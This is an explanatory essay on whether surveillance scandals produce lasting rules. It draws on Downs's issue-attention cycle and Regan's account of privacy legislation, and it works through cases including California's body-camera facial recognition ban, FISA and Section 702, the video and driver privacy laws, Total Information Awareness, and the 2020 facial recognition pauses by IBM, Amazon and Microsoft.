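# Surveillance Scandals and the Rules They Left Behind

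## What counts as a scandal, a pause and a lasting rule

Surveillance technology is equipment or software that records where people go, what they do or who they are. Police departments are its best-known users, but shops, schools and electricity companies use it too, and most of it goes into service without public debate. Occasionally a tool sets off a controversy, meaning a burst of public objection in press coverage, protests, lawsuits or official hearings. Officials and companies usually respond, for example when a manufacturer stops selling to the police or a city council votes for a ban. Scholars, lobbyists and campaigners disagree about whether such responses still have any force some years later.

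The American privacy movement of the 1970s gives some support both to the view that remedies fade along with public outrage and to the view that outrage leaves lasting law behind. California added a right to privacy to its constitution in November 1972, and the state legislature cited that right when it restricted face-scanning by police in 2019. But the decade ended without a comprehensive federal privacy law. According to Ozer (2025), the country instead got weak procedural safeguards that did not change the balance of power, and US privacy law has relied on them ever since.

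### The issue-attention cycle

*Up and Down with Ecology*, by the economist Anthony Downs (1972), is the classic account of why outrage fades. It argues that public concern about most domestic problems follows a five-stage "issue-attention cycle" that has little to do with whether the problem is getting better or worse. In the pre-problem stage the harm exists, often at its worst, but only some experts and interest groups are alarmed. Then a dramatic series of events brings "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm", and the public believes that somebody can fix the problem quickly. In the third stage people learn that a real solution costs money and also takes something away from those who benefit from the present arrangement, often millions of them. Interest declines in the fourth stage because some people lose heart, others find the subject threatening or dull, and a newer issue has begun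 to cause alarm. In the fifth, post-problem stage, the issue gets little attention for a long time, with occasional revivals of interest.

Problems that take this course tend to hurt a minority (usually under 15 percent of the population, Downs thought), to result from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and to lack lasting drama. Police surveillance fits this description well. Facial recognition software, for example, compares a face in an image with a stored collection of faces to suggest who the person is. A false match can put an innocent person in jail, but few people are ever falsely matched, and many believe the software catches criminals.

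Downs thought public outrage could have lasting results. At the height of alarm governments create new agencies, programs and policies, and these, he wrote, "almost always persist" and often go on having some effect after the public has moved on. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, an antipoverty agency that had outlived the excitement of the 1960s, though Congress replaced it with a successor agency three years after he wrote. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), by B. Guy Peters and Brian Hogwood, tested the cycle against the record of US government organizations and found that organizational activity peaks during the period of greatest public concern or just after it. This supports Downs's view that when a controversy leaves an institution behind, it does so early. It is weaker evidence on durability, since a burst of new offices shows little about how strictly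 they were run later.

### Focusing events

Downs's second stage needs a trigger, and the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied such triggers. In *After Disaster* (1997) and an article the following year, he gave a working definition of an existing term, the focusing event. Such an event is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm or points to greater harm to come, and the harm falls on a particular place or community. The public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same moment, which leaves officials and industry little time to prepare their own account.

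Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Such events can change what people in a policy field argue about, but what follows depends heavily on who has already organized around the subject. Advocates and drafts were already in place when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and Congress passed an oil pollution law within about a year and a half, ending a deadlock of more than a decade. Hurricanes had no comparable group of advocates and led to less policy change.

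Unlike an oil spill, a surveillance scandal often begins years after its cause, when outsiders first learn that a tool is in use. The Los Angeles police had used facial recognition nearly 30,000 times since 2009, and had at times denied using it at all, when the *Los Angeles Times* reported the figure in 2020, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of *AB 1034* (2023). The focusing event is the disclosure, and a journalist or a campaign group often chooses its date, which gives prepared advocates an even larger role than they have after a disaster.

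### The privacy panic cycle

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, takes a much less sympathetic view of public alarm. In ITIF's *The Privacy Panic Cycle* (2015), Daniel Castro and Alan McQuinn modelled fears about privacy on the "hype cycle", a curve that the consultancy Gartner uses to chart inflated hopes for new products. They argued that advocates exaggerate the danger, the press and politicians spread the exaggeration, the predicted harm does not arrive, and everyone forgets the episode before the next one begins. In their view, the panic causes the damage, because it scares customers away from useful products and leads policymakers to delay useful public projects such as smart meters, which report a household's electricity use automatically.

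ITIF described four stages in the public's reaction to a new technology in a press release, *New Report Illustrates How Overheated Rhetoric Creates a ‘Privacy Panic Cycle’* (2015). In "Trusting Beginnings", few people use the technology and few worry. In "Rising Panic", privacy advocates raise the alarm and fear grows until it reaches a "Height of Hysteria". In "Deflating Fears", the public comes to understand the technology and its benefits, and by "Moving On", the great majority no longer believe the warnings. ITIF's historical examples include the first portable cameras in the late 1800s, transistors, and the radio tags of the early 2000s.

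ITIF gets part of its money from companies with a stake in the argument. *Our Supporters*, its current list of donors who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, includes Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and NEC America, whose parent company sells facial recognition. The list does not show who gave money in 2015, and funding does not make an argument wrong, but it is a reason to examine closely how ITIF chose its examples.

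Adam Thierer spoke at the launch and shares ITIF's distrust of what he calls technopanics, but he complained in *New ITIF Study on “Privacy Panics”* (2015), on the blog Technology Liberation Front, that Castro and McQuinn never say what privacy harm would be serious enough to justify alarm. Without such a threshold, nobody can sort the false alarms from the true ones. Tim Henwood, writing for New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner, argued in *Panic in Privacy City* (2015) that panics are part of how societies arrive at privacy laws and norms, and that companies learn from them where the danger lies. If that is right, ITIF's tally counts some successes as false alarms, because a harm prevented because the warning changed a product or a law can look the same as a harm that was never likely.

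Facial recognition is a fair test of the theory because ITIF placed it near the peak of panic in 2015, but the peak came later. About two dozen state and local governments in the United States restricted the technology between 2019 and 2021, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal, *U.S. Cities Are Backing Off Banning Facial Recognition as Crime Rises* (2022). The feared harm also occurred. By April 2023 there were five publicly known cases in which police had wrongly arrested Black men after a false match. ITIF was right that the mood would soften, partly because the software improved. But Reuters also found that rising crime contributed to the retreat, which is closer to Downs's fourth stage, when a newer alarm displaces the old one.

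### Four conditions and five verdicts

Unless "leaving law behind" has a fixed definition, both camps can pick cases that suit them. In the strict sense, a lasting rule meets four conditions. It must be binding, which excludes a company's promises. It must still be in force five years later. Somebody must have applied it at least once, because a law that no one has tried to use may survive through neglect. Finally, there must be no easy substitute that defeats its purpose. The usual substitute is a workaround, a lawful or tolerated way to get the forbidden result, such as asking the police in the next town to run the search.

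Five years is an arbitrary cutoff, but facial recognition laws give some reason for it. Virginia reversed its ban on local police use about a year after approving it, and New Orleans reversed its own in less than two years. A rule that lasts five years has probably been through at least one election and one change in the public mood.

The test leads to five verdicts. A "lasting rule" meets all four conditions. One example is California's constitutional right to privacy, which the state's Supreme Court applied in 1975 to undercover police officers who had posed as students at a Los Angeles university. A rule was "replaced by a weaker rule" if lawmakers repealed it or now allow, under conditions, what it once forbade. Virginia's reversal is an example. A "pause that ended" is a halt that expired, or that its maker could end at will and did. A "rule on paper but not followed" remains in force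 while agencies ignore it or go around it. The Assembly committee came close to saying this in 2023 when it wrote of "widespread misuse and disregard" of California's laws on license plate readers, the cameras that log passing vehicles. "Too early to say" covers younger rules that have held so far. The ban on facial recognition that Anchorage, Alaska, passed in 2023, reported in Biometric Update's *The politics of facial recognition in the US still swings like pendulum*, cannot count as a lasting rule before 2028.

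### A worked example: California's body-camera ban

In 2019 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested facial recognition software on California's own legislators. The software wrongly matched 26 of them with mugshots, the ACLU of Southern California reported, and a few weeks later the state Senate voted on a bill to keep such software out of police body cameras. The test was a staged focusing event and hurt nobody, but it embarrassed legislators who were about to vote on the issue.

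The bill passed the Senate 22 to 15, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Passage takes 21 of the 40 senators, so the bill had one vote more than it needed. State senators had added a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Given the narrow margin, it is a reasonable guess that the clause made passage possible.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1215* (2019) was short but guarded against workarounds. It barred police from running facial recognition, or any other software that identifies people by their bodies or behavior, on an officer's camera or on footage from one. It defined "use" to include asking another agency or a private party to run the search, and its definition of an officer camera covered devices that officers carry as well as those they wear. It also gave people a private right of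 action, meaning they could sue without waiting for an official to act, but only for a court order or declaration, not for damages.

That last detail affected a San Diego program that had, since 2012, given 1,309 face recognition tablets and phones to dozens of local, state and federal agencies. Officers made more than 65,500 scans between 2016 and 2018. Police officials had objected to the ban, Voice of San Diego reported, saying officers used the devices for legitimate purposes, to identify people suspected of a crime. But the ban was binding, and the EFF reported that the operators suspended the program on January 1, 2020, the day the ban took effect, saying they were complying with the new law.

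The law was also narrow. Outside body cameras, the state hardly regulated face searches, so detectives could still run one on a still from a shop's security camera. The legislature wanted to stop officers from scanning the people they meet, and searching such stills is not an easy substitute for that. Someone who wanted to end police face searches altogether would judge the law more harshly.

The ban was due to expire on January 1, 2023. Senator Steven Bradford introduced a bill in February 2022 to extend it indefinitely, and staff of the Senate's public safety committee found no evidence that it had significantly hampered the police. That finding carries some weight because the agencies opposed to the ban had every reason to supply such evidence. But by then, an ACLU attorney told Reuters, reports of smash-and-grab robberies had caught lawmakers' attention. On May 26 the bill fell two votes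 short of passing, with 19 in favor, 9 against and 12 senators not voting, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1038* (2022).

Those 12 silent senators show what a sunset clause does. An ordinary law would have stayed in force while the legislature was undecided, but the ban expired. The same indecision then stopped nearly every later proposal. A second bill, to restore the ban until 2027, passed the Assembly by 41 votes to 17 in May 2023 and went to the Senate's inactive file that September, according to LegiScan's *CA AB1034* (2023). Meanwhile, Phil Ting, the Assembly member who wrote the original ban, had proposed allowing police use under conditions, which the ACLU opposed. Another bill to permit police use died in committee in August 2024. *Once Again, California Refused to Endorse Face Surveillance* (Cramer-Mowder and Cagle, 2024) counts this as the third such defeat in five years.

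California's ban therefore meets three of the four conditions and fails on time, after exactly three years. The verdict is a pause that ended.

### Who can make a rule

In the United States, a city council can bind its own departments, including the police, but not the state troopers or federal agents who work the same streets. A state legislature can bind every local police force, as California's did. It can also cancel or block local rules, a power called preemption, and Congress can do the same to state rules. But when Ozer wrote in November 2025, Congress had not passed a comprehensive privacy law, so most rulemaking is local. Courts make rules case by case, mostly under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches and often requires police to get a judge's warrant first. No council can repeal such a ruling, but rulings come slowly. A background paper for the California Assembly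 noted that, as of March 2020, no state or federal court had decided how the amendment applies to facial recognition.

A European regulator can respond to a scandal without a new statute, while an American city usually has to write its rule first. The European Union's general data protection law has applied since 2018, and each member state has an independent data protection authority to enforce it. An authority can act on one person's complaint, order an organization to stop using data or delete it, and impose fines of up to 20 million euros or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A separate directive, which each country writes into its own law, covers police data. Britain kept its own authority and a close version of the EU rules after leaving the Union.

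### Famous cases are a biased sample

People mostly remember the controversies that had consequences. A lawsuit or a repealed ban leaves documents and gets a second round of press coverage, while an angry council meeting that changed nothing leaves only minutes. Some tools never become controversial, as nearly happened in Los Angeles. Judging by the well-known cases therefore overstates how often outrage produces a rule.

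Some failed attempts at regulation do get noticed. Piedmont Exedra's *California kills bill regulating Flock cameras even as public rage grows* reported that California ended its 2026 session without new rules on license plate readers, for the fifth year running and amid a growing national backlash. But that bill failed in the state capital, where reporters were present, and a similar defeat in a small town would probably have gone unrecorded.

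The famous cases are also biased in the other direction, because reversals get more news coverage than rules that quietly work. When Reuters surveyed the two dozen or so restrictions on facial recognition in 2022, its story was about the few under threat. Nobody knows how many controversies came to nothing, or how many rules hold without attracting notice, so these cases cannot be used to estimate the odds that the next scandal will end in a lasting rule. They are better evidence of which features helped a rule survive once it had passed.

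## National laws that followed earlier privacy scandals

Congress has passed several narrow privacy laws after particular scandals. Five cases from the 1970s to the 2010s are old enough to show what became of each law. They concern secret wiretapping, video rentals, drivers' home addresses, a Pentagon data-mining project and the phone records of most Americans.

### Regan's explanation

*Legislating Privacy* (1995), by the political scientist Priscilla Regan, tries to explain why privacy laws come late and cover little. It traces how Congress handled government databases, wiretapping and workplace lie-detector tests. Congress passed a law on each only after years of hearings and failed bills, even though polls showed throughout that the public cared about privacy.

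Regan found that an appeal to privacy could get a problem onto the agenda, but the bill then had to get past the organizations that used the technology, such as police forces, federal agencies and employers. These were well organized and knew what they stood to lose, while the benefits of a privacy law were spread thinly over everybody. In Regan's view, privacy also tended to lose because legislators treated it as one person's wish to be left alone and weighed it against society's interest in catching criminals or preventing fraud. Regan wanted advocates to argue that privacy is a social good, partly because modern technology makes it hard for anyone to have much privacy unless everyone has some.

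### The Church Committee and the wiretapping court

On December 22, 1974, the *New York Times* reported that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had spied on antiwar activists inside the United States. A month later the Senate set up a committee under Frank Church of Idaho to investigate. The committee found that the CIA had opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million letters, and that the FBI had bugged Martin Luther King Jr.'s hotel rooms. Three American companies had given copies of international telegrams to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, for about thirty years.

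President Jimmy Carter signed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) on October 25, 1978, almost four years after The New York Times reported that the CIA had spied on Americans at home. To wiretap someone in the United States for intelligence purposes, the government now had to show a judge probable cause that the target was a foreign power or the agent of one. The judges sit on a special court that meets in secret and normally hears only the government's side. The act did not cover most of the NSA's spying from abroad.

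The agencies themselves had reasons to want a law. In 1972 the Supreme Court required warrants for wiretaps on domestic groups but left the question of foreign agents open, so neither officials nor phone companies could be sure which wiretaps were legal. President Gerald Ford's administration sent Congress its own bill in 1976. The government accepted a judge's supervision and gained legal certainty in return.

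In October 2001, after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorized the NSA to intercept some of Americans' international calls and emails without court approval. The *New York Times* revealed this in December 2005. In July 2008, Congress made much of the practice legal by adding Section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), and shielded the phone companies that had helped from lawsuits.

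FISA's 1978 court-order requirement still protects people in the United States whom the government wants to target, and the court still applies it, if imperfectly. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Congress replaced the requirement with a weaker rule for Americans' conversations with foreigners abroad.

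### Robert Bork's video rentals

In September 1987, while the Senate was considering Judge Robert Bork for the Supreme Court, the *Washington City Paper* ran a story based on a list of 146 of his video rentals. The list was harmless, included many Alfred Hitchcock and James Bond films, and played no part in the Senate's rejection of Bork (Mark, 2026, *Does a video store privacy law apply online?*). But the story alarmed members of Congress, and President Ronald Reagan signed the Video Privacy Protection Act on November 5, 1988.

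The Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988 bars a video provider from knowingly telling others what a customer watched unless the customer consents, with exceptions such as a warrant. Customers can sue for at least $2,500. The act also set an early retention limit by requiring providers to destroy old records, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2012 that customers cannot sue over that requirement, which leaves it with little force. The sponsors had also wanted to protect library records, but they dropped that half of the bill when they could not resolve how it would apply to law enforcement.

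Video shops have nearly vanished, but the act also covers "similar audio visual materials", and judges have applied it to streaming. Netflix lobbied for an amendment, signed in January 2013, that lets customers consent online to the sharing of their viewing records for up to two years at a time.

The Supreme Court is now considering how broadly the act applies online. Michael Salazar signed up for a free newsletter from 247Sports, a sports news site that Paramount owns, and watched videos on the site. Salazar alleges that a tracking tool, the Meta Pixel, sent a record of those videos to Facebook. The act protects any "subscriber of goods or services" from a video provider, and Salazar argues that a newsletter subscriber qualifies. Paramount responds that the goods or services must be audiovisual. Otherwise, its lawyers argue, someone who bought a bandanna from the company could sue over videos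 they had watched separately.

The justices heard the case on October 14, 2026, and reporters disagreed about which side they seemed to favor. Mark thought the justices appeared skeptical of Salazar's claims, and Law360's *Justices Appear Wary Of Broad Reach For Video Privacy Law* described several as hesitant. Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Is Leaning Toward a Digital Privacy Victory*, expected Salazar to win, perhaps with limits on later lawsuits. The court had not ruled by November 20. If Salazar loses, the act would apply less broadly to ordinary websites but would still protect people who rent videos or subscribe to them.

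The outside briefs in the case show who has a stake in the law today. The Supreme Court docket, *Michael Salazar, Petitioner v. Paramount Global, dba 247Sports* (2025), lists two filed a week after Salazar's own brief, one of them from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group. Eleven were filed a week after Paramount's brief, including briefs from Meta, the Motion Picture Association and the US Chamber of Commerce. Few of these organizations would have had a reason to care about a law on video shops in 1988, and the act, which has lasted, might not have passed so easily if they had.

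### Rebecca Schaeffer and drivers' records

On July 18, 1989, an obsessed fan shot the actress Rebecca Schaeffer at the door of her Los Angeles apartment. A private investigator had found her address for him in California Department of Motor Vehicles records. The Driver's Privacy Protection Act became law on September 13, 1994, as part of a large crime bill. By then, its supporters in Congress were also pointing to anti-abortion activists who used license plates to trace doctors and patients.

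The Driver's Privacy Protection Act forbids state DMVs to disclose personal information from their records except for 14 permitted uses. *What's Driving the Rise in Driver's Privacy Protection Act Litigation?* (2026), by Venable, a law firm that advises businesses, describes these uses. They include insurance, vehicle safety, litigation and some checks on customers' details. Police and other government agencies may use the records for their official work, and licensed private investigators kept access for purposes on the list. Anyone who obtains the data must also follow these limits, and victims can sue for at least $2,500 per violation.

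The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the Driver's Privacy Protection Act in 2000 against a challenge from South Carolina, and in 2013 it stopped lawyers from using DMV records to find clients. According to the law firm Venable, lawsuits under the act have multiplied since 2020, first over data breaches and the sale of records, and more recently over license plate readers. A plate number by itself generally falls outside the act, according to the National Law Review's *Plaintiffs’ Bar Revs Up Claims Under the Driver’s Privacy Protection Act* (2026), but a private company may break the law if it matches the number to a DMV record to learn the owner's name for a purpose the act does not permit.

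Some parking companies photograph cars in private lots, look up the owners and mail them a demand for money. In one Florida case, described on LexBlog, the plaintiff complained of a notice that looked like an official citation and was for $90 plus a $4.99 surcharge. The judge's May 1, 2026 order did not decide whether the company's alleged use of DMV records was lawful. A federal judge in Illinois dismissed a similar case on March 30, and the plaintiffs filed an amended complaint three weeks later, as Landers reported in *Parking Privacy Lawsuit Refiled After Federal Judge’s Dismissal*.

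A suit against Carfax, which sells vehicle histories, got further. In March 2026 a federal judge in Maryland refused to dismiss a claim that the company had sold a driver's details from a crash report, but called Carfax's main defense "well-taken", according to The National Law Review's *Carfax Motion to Dismiss Denied in DPPA Crash-Report Data Sales Case* (2026). People still sue under the Driver's Privacy Protection Act, but it is less clear how often they win against these newer practices, and the courts have not agreed on what counts as a motor vehicle record.

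The 1994 act was prompted by stalking, but it now largely fails to hide an address from a stalker who already knows the person's name. Websites sell home addresses that they compile from property records, voter rolls and other sources, so such a stalker hardly needs the DMV. In July 2020 a gunman who had gathered the home address of Esther Salas, a federal judge, killed her son at the family's front door. Congress responded in December 2022 with a law that lets federal judges, but not the general public, demand that websites remove their addresses. The 1994 act still makes it hard to turn a plate number into a name, because the DMV's file has no easy substitute for that purpose.

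### Total Information Awareness

In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began work on Total Information Awareness, a set of tools meant to spot terrorists by searching travel, credit card, medical and other records. Related research aimed to recognize people from a distance by their faces and the way they walked. The project's director was John Poindexter, a former national security adviser whose Iran-Contra convictions had been overturned on appeal. The *New York Times* described the project on November 9, 2002, and columnists and civil liberties groups on the left and right attacked it.

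Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon won an amendment in February 2003 that barred the use of Total Information Awareness on Americans without Congress's approval. DARPA renamed the system Terrorism Information Awareness in May. The defense spending law of September 30, 2003 cut off the program's money and closed Poindexter's office, less than eleven months after the newspaper story.

The same provision, however, made an exception for certain counterterrorism tools for foreign intelligence, which it left to a classified annex. Lawmakers with access to the annex knew that parts of the program would continue, although Congress had publicly ended it. In February 2006 the *National Journal* reported that some of the program's main components had moved to a research group at NSA headquarters under new code names. The prototype that tied the tools together was renamed "Basketball".

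Congress had targeted a named program and a particular office, and neither came back. But it wrote no general rule about searching Americans' records for suspicious patterns, so the next agency that wanted to do so faced no new obstacle. If Congress meant to stop the work, its rule was not followed in practice, and Congress itself had supplied the workaround.

### Snowden and the phone records

On June 5, 2013, the *Guardian* published a secret court order that required Verizon to give the NSA its customers' call records every day. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they had said. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked the order. The government had persuaded the FISA court that Section 215 of the Patriot Act of 2001 covered all these records because they were "relevant" to terrorism investigations.

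*USA Today* reported in May 2006 that the NSA was building a database of Americans' calls, but two of the three companies it named denied taking part, and the story led to no restrictions. Snowden later supplied a document that the government could not plausibly deny. The document let the ACLU sue, and in May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 had never authorized the program. By then, a government oversight board had looked for a terrorism case in which the program had made a concrete difference and found none.

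Section 215 was due to expire on June 1, 2015, and senators who wanted to renew it unchanged could not find the votes. President Barack Obama signed the USA FREEDOM Act the day after Section 215 lapsed, almost exactly two years after the first disclosure. The act ended bulk collection, effective November 29, 2015, and left the records with the phone companies. The NSA could then obtain them only with a court's approval and for a specific search term, such as a suspect's number.

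The system that replaced the NSA's bulk phone program did not last long. In 2018 the agency announced that it was deleting the records it had collected since 2015, because phone companies had sent it some that it had no right to receive, and by 2019 it had stopped using the system. The oversight board later put the cost at about $100 million and found that the system had given the FBI new information only twice. Congress let the underlying power expire in March 2020. The end of the bulk program has therefore lasted, but it did not bind everyone who searches call records. Under a separate program called Hemisphere, AT&T searched its vast store of records for police, and Senator Ron Wyden complained in 2023 that this was still going on.

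### Section 702 at the end of 2026

Snowden's documents also exposed what the NSA collected under Section 702, a power Congress has kept renewing. Section 702 lets the government choose foreigners outside the country and order American communications companies to hand over their messages. A judge approves the general procedures each year but not the individual targets. The collection includes Americans' messages to and from those foreigners, and FBI agents can search it for an American's name without a warrant. Agencies collect the messages of hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year, and the government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the program, according to *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026).

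Congress renewed Section 702 of FISA in 2012, 2018 and 2024. In 2024 a House amendment to require warrants for searches about Americans failed on a 212–212 tie. The renewal did require FBI agents to get a supervisor's approval before such searches, except in emergencies. The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026) quotes a newspaper editorial saying that the Justice Department's inspector general found in October 2025 that the FBI had carried out these changes. A party to the dispute chose that quotation, but the finding comes from an official whose job is to look for faults in the department.

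The 2024 law ran for only two years. Congress passed a short extension in April 2026, and on April 29 the House voted 235 to 191 for three more years (Bloomberg Government, *House Backs Controversial Spy Powers Law After Several Tries*, 2026). The next day the two chambers could agree only on a six-week extension, which moved the expiration date from April 30 to June 12, 2026 (Congress, 2026). The House rejected another extension on June 11, and the power expired at midnight the following day, its first lapse since 2008.

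Accounts differ on why Congress missed the deadline to extend FISA Section 702. The Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program* (2026) attributed this to President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a top housing official, to run the Office of the Director of National Intelligence temporarily. EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) blamed Republican leaders for refusing to allow votes on reforms. The two explanations are compatible, since Democrats who might have accepted a renewal without reforms had less reason to do so once they distrusted the person in charge.

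The expiry changed little. The FISA court had already approved the program's procedures for another year, and the law lets collection continue until that approval runs out on March 17, 2027. Companies must still hand over messages. A month after the lapse, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) found lawmakers in no rush to act.

The argument resumed after the November elections, when Democrats won majorities in both chambers of the next Congress. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, described a plan to attach a renewal to the annual defense bill before the new members arrive, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wanted to act in 2026 and warned that early 2027 would bring "a very different 702". Wyden, still in the Senate 23 years after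 the fight over Total Information Awareness, opposed renewal without major reforms and said he had never felt so close to getting them, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). As of November 20, the expired power had not been renewed, but the collection continued.

A sunset clause on a surveillance power should work against the agencies that use it, just as the one on California's ban on facial recognition in police body cameras worked against the ban's supporters. The clause on Section 215 did work against the agencies, but the court's annual approval of surveillance under Section 702 has so far protected them from that law's deadline.

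### Regan's argument and the five cases

| Scandal | Became public | Law signed | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies' spying on Americans | December 1974 | October 1978 | 3 years 10 months |
| Bork's video rentals | September 1987 | November 1988 | 1 year 1 month |
| Schaeffer's murder | July 1989 | September 1994 | 5 years 2 months |
| Total Information Awareness | November 2002 | September 2003 | 11 months |
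| Snowden's disclosures | June 2013 | June 2015 | 2 years |

These intervals look short because they begin only when the public found out. By 1974 the NSA had been collecting telegrams for about three decades, and by 2013 it had been collecting Americans' phone records for more than eleven years. Much of the delay that Regan described can come before a scandal, which can then end it.

Regan's point about organized interests holds up well. Congress moved fastest against an experimental project that no agency yet depended on and a business made up largely of small shops. It took longest to protect drivers' records, and the insurers, investigators and many other businesses that used them got exceptions. Bulk phone collection ended after an official board found little use for it, but every attempt to add a warrant requirement to Section 702, which supplies intelligence for the president's briefing,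 has failed. The laws are also as narrow as Regan would expect, covering records of rented films but not of borrowed books.

The claim about how people talk about privacy is harder to confirm. Legislators could sympathize with Bork and Schaeffer as individuals. Regan thought such cases gave privacy a weak basis, yet both led to statutes that still work. Total Information Awareness and the phone records program affected nearly everyone, and Congress stopped both, which fits Regan's advice to argue from the common interest. But those two programs also had the weakest record of usefulness, and five cases are too few to separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the opposition.

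All five are also cases in which a law passed. After the 2018 Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which Facebook users' data was misused for political campaigns, Congress held hearings and regulators fined Facebook $5 billion, but no federal privacy statute followed. Including scandals like this one would make Congress look slower and would probably strengthen Regan's case.

*Legislating Privacy* is mainly about how privacy laws pass, but their survival seems to depend more on who can enforce them. The video and driver laws each let people sue, with a guaranteed minimum award. Illinois gave its residents a similar right in its 2008 law on fingerprints and face scans. FISA also lets people sue, but its targets seldom learn that they were under surveillance. In 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had intercepted their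 messages or was about to. By contrast, a website visitor can have an expert check whether a page sends data to Facebook.

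## Company pauses on surveillance products

A company can respond to an outcry faster than a legislature because it can stop selling a product without a vote. Police in Minneapolis killed George Floyd on May 25, 2020, and protests against racism in policing spread across the United States. Between June 8 and June 11, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each announced limits on their facial recognition business. The announcements sounded alike, but differences in their wording determined what each company could go on selling.

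### IBM's exit

IBM (2020) announced its decision in a June 8 letter to five Democratic members of Congress. Most of the letter dealt with police reform and job training, with one short sentence about products: "IBM no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software." On its face, this was the broadest of the three announcements because it applied to all customers, not only the police.

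Before IBM decided to leave the face recognition business, Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, found that its product had an error rate of almost 35 percent for darker-skinned women and under 1 percent for lighter-skinned men, according to Consumer Reports. An IBM representative said the company had made the decision over several months and would still support existing clients as needed, according to Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020).

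The words "general purpose" did not rule out systems built for one customer. Later in 2020 Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, signed a £7 million contract for IBM to supply the software that officers use to search police databases, including by biometric match, according to Biometric Update's *Home Office signs £7M deal with IBM to build controversial biometric database*. A much larger contract followed in June 2023. In its award notice, the Home Office (2023) listed five stages of work, starting with fingerprints and ending with "Facial matching for law enforcement use-case".

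In *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, Wilding put the value of the 2023 contract at £54.7 million and contrasted it with IBM's earlier statements. In September 2020 the company had described one-to-many matching, which compares one photo with a whole database, as the type of facial recognition "most likely to be used for mass surveillance". The British platform does this kind of matching. An IBM spokesman denied any conflict and said the platform could not take in video, which it would need to pick faces out of a crowd.

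IBM's defense is consistent with the wording of its 2020 promise, but only because the promise ruled out so little. TechSpot found that the blog post announcing the promise had disappeared from IBM's website, apparently in early 2022. IBM's exit from general-purpose software has not kept it out of police face matching. The contract's first term is five years, with an option for three more.

### Amazon's one-year halt

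Amazon's Rekognition is an image-analysis service that customers rent through the company's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Amazon announced its halt on June 10 in a two-paragraph statement, *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*. Groups that search for trafficking victims and missing children could keep using the service. Amazon hoped the year "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules".

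Congress had not passed rules on facial recognition by May 18, 2021, when Amazon indefinitely extended its moratorium on police use of its software. The ACLU (2021) responded that the threats from police use were "identical today". Amazon declined to give further detail, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon extends police facial recognition moratorium*.

The binding version of the halt is in the AWS terms of service, and it is narrower than the announcement. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* reports that an archived copy of the terms from June 24, 2020 did not mention the halt, and that copies from June 26 onward limited it to criminal investigations. The terms published in May 2026 keep that limit, barring "police departments" from using one feature, face comparison, in criminal investigations and exempting searches for missing persons.

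The clauses just before that one set conditions for any "Law Enforcement Agency" that uses face comparison in criminal investigations. A trained person must examine the evidence independently before acting on a match. The agency must tell the public how it uses the system and, except in emergencies, must get a warrant or similar approval before using it to follow someone over time. These conditions would have little purpose if no law enforcement agency could use the feature. AWS defines a law enforcement agency but not a police department, so a federal bureau could plausibly count as a law enforcement agency without counting as a police department.

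That ambiguity soon mattered, when FedScoop reported in January 2024 that the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) was starting a project with Rekognition. The Justice Department's description mentioned finding nudity, weapons, explosives and "other identifying information" in images, but not facial recognition. Neither Amazon nor the department would tell FedScoop whether the FBI had access to the face features. Amazon told Computer Weekly that nothing in the disclosure showed a violation and that Rekognition has many functions unrelated to faces. Both points may be true, but nobody outside the two organizations can check them.

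A former employee, Charles Forrest, has also alleged in a British lawsuit that Amazon sold Rekognition to UK police. Amazon denies breaking its promise, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition*.

### Microsoft's condition

On June 11, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would not sell facial recognition to US police departments "until we have a national law in place grounded in human rights" (quoted in *Microsoft says it won't sell facial recognition software to police*, Los Angeles Times, 2020). Smith added that no US police department was then buying the software from Microsoft, so the company was giving up only possible future sales.

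Microsoft has since made its promise more precise and in some respects broader. The June 2026 version of its *Transparency Note* bars use "by or for" state or local police, and customers must agree to this when they set up the service. The word "for" covers contractors who run searches on behalf of the police, a workaround that Amazon's wording leaves open. Microsoft also forbids police anywhere in the world to run live facial recognition on body-worn or dashboard cameras. It had earlier refused a California police department that wanted to do this, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*.

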